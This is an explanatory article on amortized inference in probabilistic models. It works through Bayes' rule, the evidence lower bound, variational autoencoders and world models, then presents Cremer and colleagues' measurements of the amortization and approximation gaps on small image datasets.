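# Amortized inference and the amortization gap in neural world models

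## Background: hidden causes, posteriors and approximate answers

Amortized inference is a machine learning technique for estimating quantities that nobody can observe directly. Engineers train a neural network on many cases so that it can estimate the hidden causes of each new observation in one fast pass. The amortization gap is the accuracy lost compared with working out each case separately. Researchers use the technique in models of images, in models that track a changing environment and in scientific work with simulators, and some psychologists think that human judgment works in a similar way. The underlying ideas from probability theory are easiest to see in an example small enough to solve by hand.

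### A fault with two possible causes

Suppose a water pump has broken down, and the cause is either a clogged filter or a worn bearing, but not both. The mechanic knows from past repairs that the filter causes 80% of breakdowns and the bearing causes 20%. She can't see inside the pump, but she can hear it grinding. Pumps grind in 10% of breakdowns caused by a clogged filter and in 70% of those caused by a worn bearing.

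The cause of the breakdown is a latent variable, z, meaning a quantity that is part of the model but never appears in the data. The grinding noise is the observation, x. The 80/20 split is the prior, p(z), which is what the mechanic believes before she hears anything. The 10% and 70% are the likelihood, p(x|z), which is how probable the noise is under each cause. Together, the prior and likelihood make a generative model, a probability model of how hidden causes produce observations. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) compares this to an astronomer writing down equations of motion to model how galaxies form. The mechanic needs to reason in the opposite direction, from the noise back to its cause.

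Bayes' rule does this in two steps. The mechanic first multiplies prior by likelihood for each cause, which gives the joint probability p(x, z):

- clogged filter and grinding: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- worn bearing and grinding: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14

She then adds the two numbers to get 0.22, which is the evidence p(x), the overall probability that a broken pump grinds. Dividing each joint probability by the evidence gives 0.36 for the filter and 0.64 for the bearing. These two probabilities make up the posterior, p(z|x), the probability distribution over the latent variable given the observation. In symbols, p(z|x) = p(x, z) / p(x). The noise is seven times as likely with a worn bearing, but a filter fault was four times as probable beforehand, so the odds are 7 to 4 in favour of the bearing.

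The posterior can also be used to make forecasts. Suppose the mechanic restarts the pump without repairing it, and a pump in this state has a 60% chance of seizing within the hour if the bearing is worn and a 10% chance if the filter is clogged. The chance that this pump seizes is then 0.64 × 0.6 + 0.36 × 0.1, or about 42%. Statisticians call such a forecast the posterior predictive distribution. It averages over all the possible causes, weighted by their posterior probabilities, instead of using only the most likely one.

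### Why the exact answer is often out of reach

Only the sum in this calculation can require a lot of computation. With one latent variable that takes a handful of values, a computer can list them all. Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018), in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, treat this as workable as long as the number of values is not too large. But the list grows exponentially with the number of latent variables. A machine with 30 parts, each either working or faulty, has more than a billion possible states. With 300 parts, the number of states has 91 digits.

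The same thing happens in ordinary statistical models. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) gives the example of a model that sorts n measurements into K clusters, where each measurement's cluster is unknown. Each term in the sum is easy to calculate, but there are K^n terms, one for every way of assigning the measurements to clusters. When the latent variables are continuous, an integral replaces the sum, and if a neural network links them to the observations, that integral generally has no closed form.

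For any one combination of causes, computing the joint probability p(x, z) takes a couple of evaluations of the model. The hard part is summing it over all combinations to get the evidence. The posterior is the joint probability divided by the evidence, so, as Kingma and Welling point out, either both can be computed or neither can.

Some posteriors can be written down exactly. In *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, Chen (2026) works through one example, probabilistic principal component analysis, where every relation is linear and all the noise follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). Chen notes that the exact solution depends on these strong assumptions. The formulas no longer apply once a neural network replaces the linear map.

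### The closest member of a simple family

Statisticians have two main ways to approximate a posterior they can't compute. One is sampling. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods generate a long chain of values for the latent variables, built so that in the long run values appear in proportion to their posterior probability. The other is variational inference, which uses optimization instead. The statistician chooses a set of simple distributions, called the variational family, and searches it for the one closest to the posterior.

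Sampling is slower than variational inference but is guaranteed to be exact in the limit, so Blei and colleagues see it as suited to a small data set that took twenty years to collect. They would consider variational inference, which lacks this guarantee, for a model of a billion text documents that feeds a search engine.

"Closest" needs a measure of distance between distributions, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For an approximation q(z|x) and the true posterior p(z|x) it is

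KL(q(z|x) || p(z|x)) = E_q[ log q(z|x) − log p(z|x) ]

where E_q means the average over values of z drawn from q. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A difference of one nat between two log-probabilities means that one probability is about 2.7 times the other.

If the mechanic in the pump example ignored the noise and kept her prior of 80/20, her answer would be 0.8 × log(0.8/0.364) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.636) = 0.40 nats from the posterior. An answer of 50/50 would be only 0.04 nats away. The order of the two distributions matters, since swapping them in the first calculation gives 0.45 nats instead of 0.40.

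This asymmetry matters in practice when the family is too simple to contain the posterior. The popular mean-field family, for example, treats every latent variable as independent of the others. Suppose the evidence shows that exactly one of a machine's two parts is broken, with even odds as to which. A mean-field distribution can't represent this posterior. If it gives each part a 50% chance of being broken, it puts a 25% probability on both being broken, which the posterior rules out, so the KL divergence is infinite. The best mean-field approximation is certain that one particular part is broken and the other works, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats.

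The closest simple answer is therefore far too confident in this example. The example is extreme, but the direction of the error is typical. Blei and colleagues report that variational inference generally underestimates the spread of the posterior, and they attribute this to using KL(q || p) as the objective.

### The evidence lower bound

There is an obvious snag. The KL divergence contains the posterior, which is the very thing that nobody can compute. The way round it is an identity that takes three lines:

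log p(x) = E_q[ log p(x) ]

= E_q[ log ( p(x, z) / p(z|x) ) ]

= E_q[ log ( p(x, z) / q(z|x) ) ] + E_q[ log ( q(z|x) / p(z|x) ) ]

The first line holds because log p(x) does not depend on z, so averaging over z leaves it unchanged. The second is Bayes' rule rearranged. The third multiplies and divides by q(z|x) inside the logarithm and splits the result in two. The last term is the KL divergence from above. The term before it is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, so that

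log p(x) = ELBO + KL(q(z|x) || p(z|x))

The ELBO is called a lower bound because the KL divergence can't be negative, so the ELBO can never exceed the log-probability of the data. It is useful because it contains only the joint probability and q, both of which are easy to evaluate. In large models, the average over q is estimated from a few random draws instead of a full sum. For the fifty-fifty answer about the pump, the ELBO is 0.5 × log(0.08/0.5) + 0.5 × log(0.14/0.5) = −1.55, and calculating it doesn't require the evidence of 0.22. The log of 0.22 is −1.51, and the table shows that the ELBO and the KL divergence add up to this value whatever the answer.

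| Answer about the cause | Filter | Bearing | KL divergence (nats) | ELBO | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, ignoring the noise | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −1.91 | −1.51 |
| Even split | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.04 | −1.55 | −1.51 |
| Exact posterior | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0 | −1.51 | −1.51 |

If the generative model stays fixed, log p(x) is constant, so raising the ELBO lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. The ELBO can be computed, so we can bring q closer to the posterior even though we can't compute the posterior itself. Chen derives the same bound from Jensen's inequality, which for logarithms states that the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. His derivation shows that the bound is exact only when the ratio p(x, z) / q(z|x) is the same for every z. For the pump, 0.08/0.36 and 0.14/0.64 both round to 0.22, which is the evidence p(x).

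The ELBO alone, however, does not determine how good an approximation is. An ELBO of −1.91 could come from an excellent approximation under a model that makes the data improbable, or from a poor approximation under a model that makes the data more probable. Distinguishing these cases requires a separate estimate of log p(x). For the same reason, Blei and colleagues caution that choosing between models by comparing their bounds sometimes works in practice but has no theoretical justification.

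In most applications, the generative model's parameters also have to be learned from data. Kim and colleagues describe inference as a subroutine of this learning, because improving the model requires knowing which hidden causes probably lay behind each example. Training usually raises the ELBO with respect to the model and q together. Kingma and Welling call this "two for one", since it approximately increases the probability of the data and also improves the approximation. However, a bad approximation can harm both the individual answers and the model that learns from them.

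### Variational autoencoders and world models

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, which uses one neural network, the decoder, as the generative model and another, the encoder, as the inference network. For images, the decoder takes a short list of latent numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian prior and converts them into a probability for every pixel. The encoder takes an image and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each latent number, which together specify one member of a variational family of Gaussians, usually without correlations. Training adjusts both networks together to raise the ELBO. Here the ELBO is a reconstruction term, which is higher when the decoder can reconstruct the image from the latent numbers, minus the KL divergence between the encoder's Gaussian and the prior. The decoder receives a random draw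 from the encoder's Gaussian, and this step would normally block gradients. The method therefore computes the draw as the mean plus the standard deviation times independent noise, so that gradients can flow through the mean and the standard deviation. After training, inference for a new image takes one pass through the encoder, with no further optimization.

A world model is a learned model of an environment's hidden state, how that state changes and what observations it produces. The simplest relative is the hidden Markov model, which Kim and colleagues present as a model of sentences. At each step, the hidden state changes depending only on the previous state, then produces an observation. World models usually replace the tables of probabilities with neural networks, and the next state may also depend on an action, such as a robot's movement. The hidden state is now something like the positions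 of the objects in a room, including those outside the camera's view, and inference means updating a distribution over the current state with each new observation. With one chain and a modest number of states, a computer can do this exactly by updating a sum over past states at each step instead of listing every possible history. But Kim and colleagues also describe a version in which several independent chains jointly produce each observation, and there the computation needed for exact inference grows exponentially with the number of chains. A room with many objects that move separately is much more like this second version, so all but simple world models have to approximate the distribution, and they need a new approximation at every step.

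An inference network produces these approximate answers in one pass, with little computation. Kim and colleagues expect its output to be close to the true posterior "if the inference network is sufficiently expressive and well-trained". This is reasonable, but the condition is hard to meet because a real network has limited capacity, has seen a limited number of cases, and must use the same weights for all of them. The identity above gives a unit for measuring the resulting shortfall but does not determine its size.

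## What it means to amortize inference

Given a generative model, we can approximate the posterior for a new observation in two ways. In direct inference, we run a separate computation for each observation, such as a search through a variational family or a long Markov chain. In amortized inference, we train an inference network on many observations beforehand, then pass each new observation through it, which takes little computation.

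The term "amortized" comes from accounting. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) quotes a dictionary that defines amortization as "gradually writing off the initial cost of an asset". Here the asset is the trained network, and the computation used to train it is spread over all its later uses.

One illustration is a function of a case X and an answer δ that, for any given X, is lowest at δ = X². A direct method searches for the best δ when X is 0 and searches again when X is 1.5. An amortized method searches once, for the rule δ = X², and then computes each answer with a single multiplication. As long as every X occurs sometimes, the rule that is best for every X is also the one with the lowest average error, however often each X occurs, so training can aim at a low average error.

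This only works fully if the learned function is flexible enough. Suppose it has to be a straight line, fitted by minimizing squared error. With X spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is X − 1/6, which gives −0.17 at X = 0 instead of the correct 0. If nearly all the training cases lie close to X = 1, the best line is about 2X − 1, which gives −1 at X = 0. Training fits a function with limited capacity mainly to the common cases, which makes it less accurate on rare ones.

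### When training pays for itself

Let T be the cost of training, d the cost of one direct inference and a the cost of one pass through the network. Over N cases, direct inference costs dN and amortized inference costs T + aN. The two are equal at

N = T / (d − a)

and amortizing is cheaper beyond that point. Suppose training takes ten hours (36,000 seconds), a direct inference takes 60 seconds and a pass takes 0.01 seconds. The break-even point is 36,000 / 59.99, or about 600 cases. Someone with 100 cases should use direct inference, which would take 100 minutes. With a million cases, direct inference would take nearly two years and amortized inference less than 13 hours, including the training. Some users do have this many cases. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues mention a NASA satellite that takes about a million measurements of light spectra per day, each of which requires its own estimate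 of carbon dioxide.

Measured break-even points vary widely. *Near-instantaneous Atmospheric Retrievals and Model Comparison with FASTER* (2025), which infers the properties of exoplanet atmospheres, reports that training takes about as much computation as a single run of the standard sampling method. Amortizing therefore saves computation from about the second analysis. *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022) cites a comparison in which amortized inference broke even with a sampling method after five or fewer data sets, and comparisons between neural methods in which breaking even took dozens.

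T has to include the time spent simulating training data, which can be longer than the training itself. A user who changes the prior or the likelihood may have to train again, which adds another T. The formula also leaves out any difference in accuracy between the two methods. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024) describes a trade-off in which Markov chain Monte Carlo is accurate but computationally intensive, while amortized inference is almost instant but less reliable on any particular data set.

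Speed can also matter more than total computation. A robot that has to react within a tenth of a second can't use a method that takes 60 seconds, even if it only ever faces ten cases. Fast inference also makes new kinds of analysis practical. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (Huang, Lee and He, 2026) trains a network to help small clinical studies draw on data from earlier ones. The network takes about 8 milliseconds per data set, roughly a thousand times faster than the paper's Markov chain baselines. This speed is useful because analysts in this field have to repeat the inference for many settings and many candidate data sets.

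### From the Helmholtz machine to the variational autoencoder

The idea of amortized inference predates the term. In 1995, Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton, Radford Neal and Richard Zemel introduced the Helmholtz machine, a neural network with two sets of connections. Generative connections run from hidden causes down to the data, and recognition connections, which form an early inference network, run from the data back up to the causes. They trained the machine by maximizing a lower bound on the probability of the data.

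A companion method, the wake-sleep algorithm, alternates between training the generative and recognition connections. In the wake phase, the recognition connections infer causes for real data, and the generative connections learn to reproduce the data from those causes. In the sleep phase, the generative connections produce synthetic data, and the recognition connections learn to recover its causes.

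Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, used the term amortized inference to describe how people and robots, who solve many similar inference problems, can share computation between them. Their method learns to infer causes from observations using simulations from a generative model. In its simplest form, it estimates probabilities by counting simulated cases. If a computer simulates 1,000 breakdowns of the pump from the earlier example, about 220 of the pumps will grind, and about 140 of those will have a worn bearing. The ratio is 0.64, the posterior probability that Bayes' rule gave. As the number of simulations grows, such estimates converge to the exact values.

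Stuhlmüller and colleagues used the learned answers as proposals inside a Markov chain, which corrects for errors by accepting or rejecting each proposal. They trained on samples from 10 inference problems in a network of 120 variables and tested on a different problem in the same network. With little training, proposals that changed up to 20 variables at once did worse than ordinary sampling, which changes one variable at a time, because the chain rejected too many of them, but with more training the chain converged faster than the ordinary method.

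The variational autoencoder appeared in the same year. Kingma and Welling kept the recognition network but replaced the two objectives of wake-sleep with a single one, the ELBO. Unlike the ELBO, the two objectives together don't correspond to a bound on the probability of the data. On images of handwritten digits and faces, their method converged considerably faster than wake-sleep and reached a better bound in every experiment. Wake-sleep had the advantage of also working for discrete latent variables.

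### Two ways to train an inference network

The variational autoencoder follows one of the two main training routes, which suits cases where engineers have plenty of real observations but still have to learn the generative model. The encoder turns each observation into a distribution over the latent variables, and a random draw from that distribution gives an estimate of the ELBO. Training adjusts both the encoder and the generative model to raise that estimate. Kingma and Welling used batches of 100 observations, with one draw for each.

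Training never uses the true causes. The encoder improves because, for a given decoder, a higher ELBO means a smaller KL divergence from the approximate to the true posterior.

The other route suits scientists who already have a generative model in the form of a simulator. Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, train this way:

1. Draw a set of causes from the prior.
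2. Run the simulator on them to produce an observation.
3. Give the network the observation without the causes, and let it output a distribution over the causes.
4. Adjust the weights to raise the log-probability that this distribution gives to the causes from step 1.
5. Repeat with new draws, then pass real observations through the finished network.

This is ordinary supervised learning, with the causes as the correct answers. It doesn't require evaluating the likelihood, so it works for models that scientists can run but can't turn into a formula, such as some epidemic models. However, the generative model stays fixed, and any mistakes in it carry over to the answers. Huang and colleagues note that their network's approximation is valid only for situations that the training simulator covers.

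*From Mice to Trains* (2026) applies amortized inference to networks of animals and railway tracks. A neural network trained on simulations of how mice pass on gut microbes estimated the exchange rate in a real group of 177 mice at 0.144, with a standard deviation of only 0.009. But when the researchers ran the simulator at the estimated rates, the simulated mice had far fewer microbes in common than the real ones. The researchers attribute this mismatch mainly to the simulator, so exact inference with the same simulator would probably not have removed it.

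### Too narrow or too spread out

The routes also differ in the direction of the KL divergence. ELBO training minimizes KL(q || p), which averages over the network's own distribution q and heavily penalizes q for putting probability where the posterior p has almost none. Training on simulated pairs minimizes KL(p || q), which averages over the posterior and heavily penalizes q for leaving out values the posterior allows. If the variational family contains the exact posterior, that posterior minimizes both divergences, but otherwise the two can lead to very different approximations.

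The table shows the difference for the earlier example of a machine with two parts, exactly one of which is broken. It gives both KL divergences, in nats, for the two mean-field answers.

| Answer | ELBO route: KL from answer to posterior | Simulator route: KL from posterior to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Part A is certainly broken and part B certainly works | 0.69 | infinite |
| Each part has a 50% chance of being broken | infinite | 0.69 |

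The ELBO route puts all of its probability on one explanation. The simulator route puts half of its probability on the two explanations and the other half on two impossible states, both parts broken and neither broken.

Similar errors occur when the posterior is Gaussian. Suppose it describes two quantities, each with a standard deviation of 1, that have a correlation of 0.9, and the network can only output Gaussians without correlation. Minimizing KL(q || p) gives each quantity a standard deviation of 0.44. Minimizing KL(p || q) gives the correct value of 1, but without the correlation the distribution covers more than twice the area that it should. Ko and Domke prefer the wider answer because they can correct it afterwards by drawing samples from it and reweighting them, whereas reweighting can't recover an explanation that the network never samples.

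These are tendencies of the best answer in each family, which a real network may not find. In a simulated test in *From Mice to Trains*, none of the networks gave well-calibrated posteriors for how densely connected the mice were, even though they had trained on simulated pairs.

### Why prediction training can count as inference

Many networks are trained only to predict outcomes, not to output estimates of hidden causes. This training can still amount to amortized inference, because the best possible predictor has to take those causes into account.

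Consider cases in which a hidden cause z comes from a prior, observations x come from p(x|z), and an outcome y comes from p(y|x, z). A predictor sees x and gives a probability q(y|x) to each outcome. Its log loss on a case is −log q(y|x) for the outcome that occurs, so it is high when the predictor gave that outcome a low probability. Let π(y|x) be the posterior predictive distribution:

π(y|x) = Σ_z p(y|x, z) p(z|x)

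Among cases with the same x, the outcomes occur with exactly these probabilities. The expected log losses of the predictor and of π are therefore

R(q) = E_x[ −Σ_y π(y|x) log q(y|x) ]

R(π) = E_x[ −Σ_y π(y|x) log π(y|x) ]

and, if R(π) is finite, subtracting one from the other gives

R(q) − R(π) = E_x[ Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / q(y|x) ) ] = E_x[ KL(π || q) ]

Any predictor's expected log loss exceeds that of the posterior predictive distribution by the predictor's expected KL divergence from that distribution. Because a KL divergence is never negative, no predictor has a lower expected log loss than the posterior predictive. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) call the excess loss the amortization error in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* Prior-data fitted networks learn from synthetic data sets to make predictions on new data sets in a single pass.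 If the outcome y is the cause z itself, the same proof shows why the simulator route leads to the posterior.

For the grinding pump, the posterior predictive probability of seizing within the hour was about 42%. Suppose a network learns from thousands of records that show only whether each pump was grinding and whether it then seized, with no information about filters or bearings. The forecast with the lowest expected loss for a grinding pump is still 42%, with an expected loss of 0.68 nats. A network that forecast 60%, as if the bearing were known to be worn, would have an expected loss of 0.75 nats. The difference of 0.07 is the KL divergence between the two forecasts.

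The prior in this result is the mix of cases in the training data, which may not match anyone's beliefs or the cases the network is later given. The result also applies only to outputs, so a network could forecast 42% without representing filters or bearings internally. And nobody can tell from a training loss of 0.75 that the error is 0.07 without knowing that the minimum is 0.68. Hülskamp and colleagues point out that nobody can compute the exact predictive distribution for the priors behind current networks of this type.

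Zammit-Mangion and colleagues note that training with squared error gives the posterior mean, and that other losses give the posterior variance or quantiles. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) therefore counts networks that output a single estimate as amortized inference, alongside those that output a whole distribution. It also includes networks that only speed up a conventional sampler.

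### Hard cases for the definition

A system performs amortized inference only if there is a posterior, or a posterior predictive distribution, for its answers to approximate. Doing a lot of computation up front so that each later use takes little is not enough. Some examples are harder to classify.

A table of stored answers is amortized inference in a limited sense. The mechanic could calculate the posterior for a grinding pump and for a quiet one, write both on a card and never use Bayes' rule again. Her answers would be exact, with no amortization gap. But the table has no entry for an observation that isn't on it, and covering every combination of 30 yes-or-no observations would take more than a billion entries. A system that looks up the most similar stored cases and combines their answers can handle new observations, and Stuhlmüller and colleagues used this technique for continuous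 quantities. Such a system is a learned function from cases to answers, even though it contains no neural network.

The Kalman filter, which tracks a moving object through noisy readings, is harder to classify. It predicts the object's position, then moves the prediction towards the new reading by a fraction of the difference, called the gain. If the prediction is 10, the reading is 12 and the gain is 0.8, the new estimate is 11.6. For a linear model with Gaussian noise, this is the exact posterior mean. The gains depend on the noise levels but not on the readings, so an engineer can calculate them all in advance. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues define amortized rules broadly, to include any formula that takes effort to construct but little computation to use, such as their X² example. The Kalman filter fits that definition. If amortization requires learning from many cases, the filter is instead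 direct inference that takes little computation. It has no amortization gap under either definition.

An image classifier trained with log loss might give a photograph a 90% probability of showing a cat. By the proof above, the ideal output is the posterior probability of the label given the photograph, under the training distribution, so the classifier approximates a posterior. But nobody has written down the prior and likelihood, so there is no direct inference to compare it with and no value for d in the cost formula. We can reasonably call this amortized inference in an implicit model, though its error is very hard to measure.

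Engineers often train a small network to copy the outputs of a larger one. The computation formula fits this, with d as the large network's computation per case. Whether the copying amortizes inference depends on what the large network computes. If its outputs approximate a posterior, the small network amortizes that inference and inherits the large network's errors. If the large network generates pictures in the style of a particular painter, the small network saves computation but doesn't amortize inference, because no posterior is involved.

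Some game programs train a network to suggest the moves that a long search would choose, which also replaces repeated computation with one fast pass. In chess, this is better described as amortized optimization, because both players can see the whole board, so there is no hidden state to infer, and the target is a good move instead of a probability distribution over causes. In poker, a network that estimated the opponent's cards from the betting would be doing amortized inference.

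### Reusing an answer and learning a function

Researchers use "amortized inference" in two easily confused senses. In one, a person or program reuses particular past inferences. For example, a mechanic who has concluded that a pump's bearing is probably worn can use that conclusion when a customer asks whether the pump will seize. *A Universal Marginalizer for Amortized Inference in Generative Models* (2017) quotes Samuel Gershman and Noah Goodman on the ability to "flexibly reuse inferences so as to answer a variety of related queries". Many later authors cite their 2014 paper for the concept. *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) likewise starts from the idea that past computations can support future ones.

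In the other sense, amortization means learning a general function from cases to answers. *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (2019) describes it as a regression problem, in which one function learns to predict the result that separate optimization would give for each case. The encoder of a variational autoencoder works this way. What it learned from any one image is mixed with everything else in its weights, and it stores no individual past answers. *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2016) covers both senses with a definition that includes previous solutions "or other pre-computation".

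Reusing earlier answers and training a network lead to different errors. With reuse, the order of the questions can matter, and a wrong answer can often be traced to an earlier one. The mechanic who was wrong about the bearing will also be wrong about the seizure. Psychologists have used such order effects to test whether people amortize. A trained network with fixed weights gives the same answer whichever question came before, and its errors depend on its capacity and the cases it trained on. The two methods can also be combined, as in the loop Stuhlmüller and colleagues propose, where a system solves one problem, trains on the resulting samples and uses what it has learned to solve the next.

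The amortization gap measures how much worse the shared learned function's answer for a case is than the best answer the same variational family could give if it were optimized for that case alone.

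## The amortization gap in variational autoencoders

An encoder's approximate posterior can differ from the true posterior because no member of the variational family matches the true posterior's shape, or because the encoder doesn't output the best member of the family for that observation. In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) measured how much each error contributes.

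Their decomposition compares the encoder's approximate posterior, q, with q*, the best member of the same family for the same observation x. Writing L for the ELBO,

log p(x) − L[q] = ( log p(x) − L[q*] ) + ( L[q*] − L[q] )

inference gap = approximation gap + amortization gap

The approximation gap would remain even if we optimized q for this one observation. Because any ELBO falls short of log p(x) by a KL divergence, the same decomposition holds for KL divergences, with p short for p(z|x):

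KL(q || p) = KL(q* || p) + ( KL(q || p) − KL(q* || p) )

Neither part can be negative, because log p(x) is at least as high as any ELBO and q* has the highest ELBO in a family that includes q. The amortization gap is a difference between two KL divergences, and in general it is not the KL divergence from q to q*. But if the family contains the true posterior, q* is that posterior, so the approximation gap is zero and the amortization gap is KL(q || p).

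### An example with known answers

Let N(m, v) be a Gaussian with mean m and variance v. Suppose a hidden quantity z follows N(0, 1) and we observe x, which is z plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. The marginal distribution of x is then N(0, 2). The prior and the observation are equally informative, so the posterior mean is halfway between 0 and x, and the posterior is N(x/2, 1/2).

Now suppose the encoder can output any Gaussian, so the approximation gap is zero. It always gives the correct variance, and it gives the correct mean, x/2, when x is between −3 and 3. Outside that range, its mean stays at 1.5 for larger x and −1.5 for smaller x. A network with limited capacity could easily make this kind of error where training cases are few.

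For two Gaussians with the same variance v, the KL divergence is the squared difference between their means divided by 2v. Here 2v is 1, so beyond 3 the amortization gap is

( |x|/2 − 1.5 )²

At x = 6, the correct mean is 3 and the encoder's is 1.5, which gives a gap of 2.25 nats. The log-probability of the observation is −10.27 and the encoder's ELBO is −12.52. The probability that z is above 3 is 50% under the posterior and 1.7% under the encoder's distribution.

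The average gap is much smaller. Only 3.4% of observations lie beyond 3 in either direction, most of them only slightly, so the gap averages about 0.004 nats over all cases. An observation as extreme as 6 occurs about once in 45,000 cases. Someone who looked only at the average would think this encoder was almost perfect.

Restricting the family can add an approximation gap. If the encoder could only output Gaussians with a variance of 1, the best available approximation would be N(x/2, 1), which is 0.15 nats from the posterior for every x. The same error in the mean would still add 2.25 nats at x = 6, making the inference gap 2.40 nats.

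### Estimating the gaps in a real model

In a variational autoencoder trained on images, log p(x) and q* are unknown, so Cremer and colleagues estimated both for each image, keeping the trained decoder fixed.

To find q*, they gave each image its own mean and variance for every latent variable instead of using the encoder. They started these at the prior's mean and variance and adjusted them to raise the ELBO. Every 100 optimization steps, they compared the average ELBO with the best average so far, and they stopped after ten checks in a row without improvement.

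They estimated log p(x) with the higher of two lower bounds. The simpler bound, from importance weighting, is the log of the average of p(x, z) / q(z|x) over many values of z drawn from q. In the earlier example of the grinding pump, the even-split answer gives a ratio of 0.08/0.5 = 0.16 for the filter and 0.14/0.5 = 0.28 for the bearing. Over many draws the average approaches 0.22, the evidence. The ELBO averages the logs of these ratios, whereas this bound takes the log of their average, so it gets closer to log p(x) as the number of draws increases. Cremer and colleagues used 5,000 draws.

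The other bound came from annealed importance sampling, which moves samples gradually from the prior to the posterior and weights each one along the way. This estimate used 100 chains per image, each with 10,000 intermediate distributions. The chains start from the prior, so a bad encoder can't distort the result.

Annealed importance sampling can still underestimate log p(x). Bidirectional Monte Carlo was used to check the size of this error on images simulated from the trained model. The latent values that produced a simulated image are an exact sample from its posterior. Chains run backwards from that sample give an upper bound on log p(x), so the true value must lie between this bound and the lower bound from annealed importance sampling. The two bounds were within 0.1 nats of each other for the simpler image sets and within 1 nat for the hardest one. The check is only good if the simulated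 images resemble real ones.

Underestimating log p(x) makes the approximation gap look too small but doesn't change the amortization gap, because that gap is the difference between two ELBOs. If the search for q* stops too early, the amortization gap looks too small and the approximation gap too large.

### Results on small images

Cremer and colleagues measured the gaps on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They rounded every colour value in the photographs to 0 or 1 because they couldn't check their estimates of log p(x) on the original version in a reasonable time. The encoders output Gaussians without correlations. The table gives the average gaps in nats per image.

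| Image set | Images measured | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Inference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,000 | 3.06 | 4.22 | 7.28 |
| Binarized CIFAR-10 | 100 | 14.75 | 37.47 | 52.22 |

The amortization gap accounts for about half of the inference gap on digits and nearly three quarters on photographs. It is also larger on photographs in absolute terms, partly because a binarized photograph contains 3,072 values and a digit only 784. Even per value, it is about seven times as large on photographs as on digits.

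They repeated the experiment with a more flexible output distribution, a Gaussian transformed by a series of invertible functions called a normalizing flow. On photographs, this reduced the approximation gap to 1.60 nats, but the amortization gap was 42.12 nats, so most of the error remained.

These results are from 2018, on models that are tiny by current standards, and the photograph figures come from only 100 images. All the images came from the training sets, so the figures show how well the encoders handled images they had trained on. They provide little evidence about how the gap scales in much larger models.

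### Larger encoders and richer output distributions

If a limited encoder causes the amortization gap, a larger one should reduce it. Cremer and colleagues increased the number of units per hidden layer from 200 to 500 and retrained the models. The amortization gap fell from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on digits and from 4.22 to 3.09 on clothing. The approximation gap didn't shrink, and on clothing it rose from 3.06 to 3.65.

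As an extreme case, they trained a variational autoencoder on digits, discarded its encoder and kept the decoder fixed so that the true posteriors could no longer change. They then trained new encoders for this decoder that had no hidden layers and could therefore compute only linear functions of the pixels. With a Gaussian output, the amortization gap was 43.22 nats and the approximation gap was 1.91 nats.

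Replacing the Gaussian with a flow reduced the amortization gap to 12.86 nats, and a flow with extra auxiliary variables reduced it to 13.10. A better variational family alone could have reduced the inference gap by at most 1.91 nats, the size of the approximation gap, but the inference gap fell by more than 31 nats. The flow has its own parameters and its transformations resemble neural network layers, so it also gave the linear encoder the capacity it lacked.

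Many researchers had proposed richer variational families and attributed their better results to a closer fit to the shape of the posterior. Cremer and colleagues point out that some of these improvements may have come from a smaller amortization gap instead. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to measure q* as well as the ELBO.

### How the decoder adapts to the encoder

The approximation gaps on digits and clothing are surprisingly small, given that a neural network decoder could produce posteriors of almost any shape. They are small because training also changes the decoder, and the true posterior depends on the decoder. Training can raise the ELBO by making the images more probable or by changing the decoder so that its posterior is one the encoder can output.

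Cremer and colleagues tested this by measuring how closely an uncorrelated Gaussian could fit the posteriors of different models. If the decoder adapts, a Gaussian should fit well when the model was trained with a Gaussian encoder and badly when it was trained with a more flexible one. The table gives the KL divergence from the best Gaussian to the posterior, in nats, calculated from their reported bounds.

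| Image set | Model trained with a Gaussian encoder | Model trained with a flexible encoder |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.43 | 24.60 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.06 | 35.05 |
| Binarized CIFAR-10 | 14.75 | 41.06 |

Decoders with more capacity also adapted better. On digits, the approximation gap for a Gaussian encoder was 3.90 nats with no hidden layers in the decoder, 1.83 with two and 1.63 with four.

The training schedule also matters. In the main experiments, Cremer and colleagues gradually introduced the ELBO's entropy term, which favours spread-out approximate posteriors, early in training. When they trained on digits without this gradual introduction, a Gaussian came within 2.73 nats of the true posteriors of the model with the flexible encoder, compared with 24.60 nats with it. The model had learned nearly Gaussian posteriors even though its encoder could represent more complex ones.

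*The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) illustrates the problem with a toy model whose true posterior isn't Gaussian for any x. Training with a Gaussian encoder restricts the decoder to a mostly linear function of z, so the learned model fails to reproduce the real relationship between z and x.

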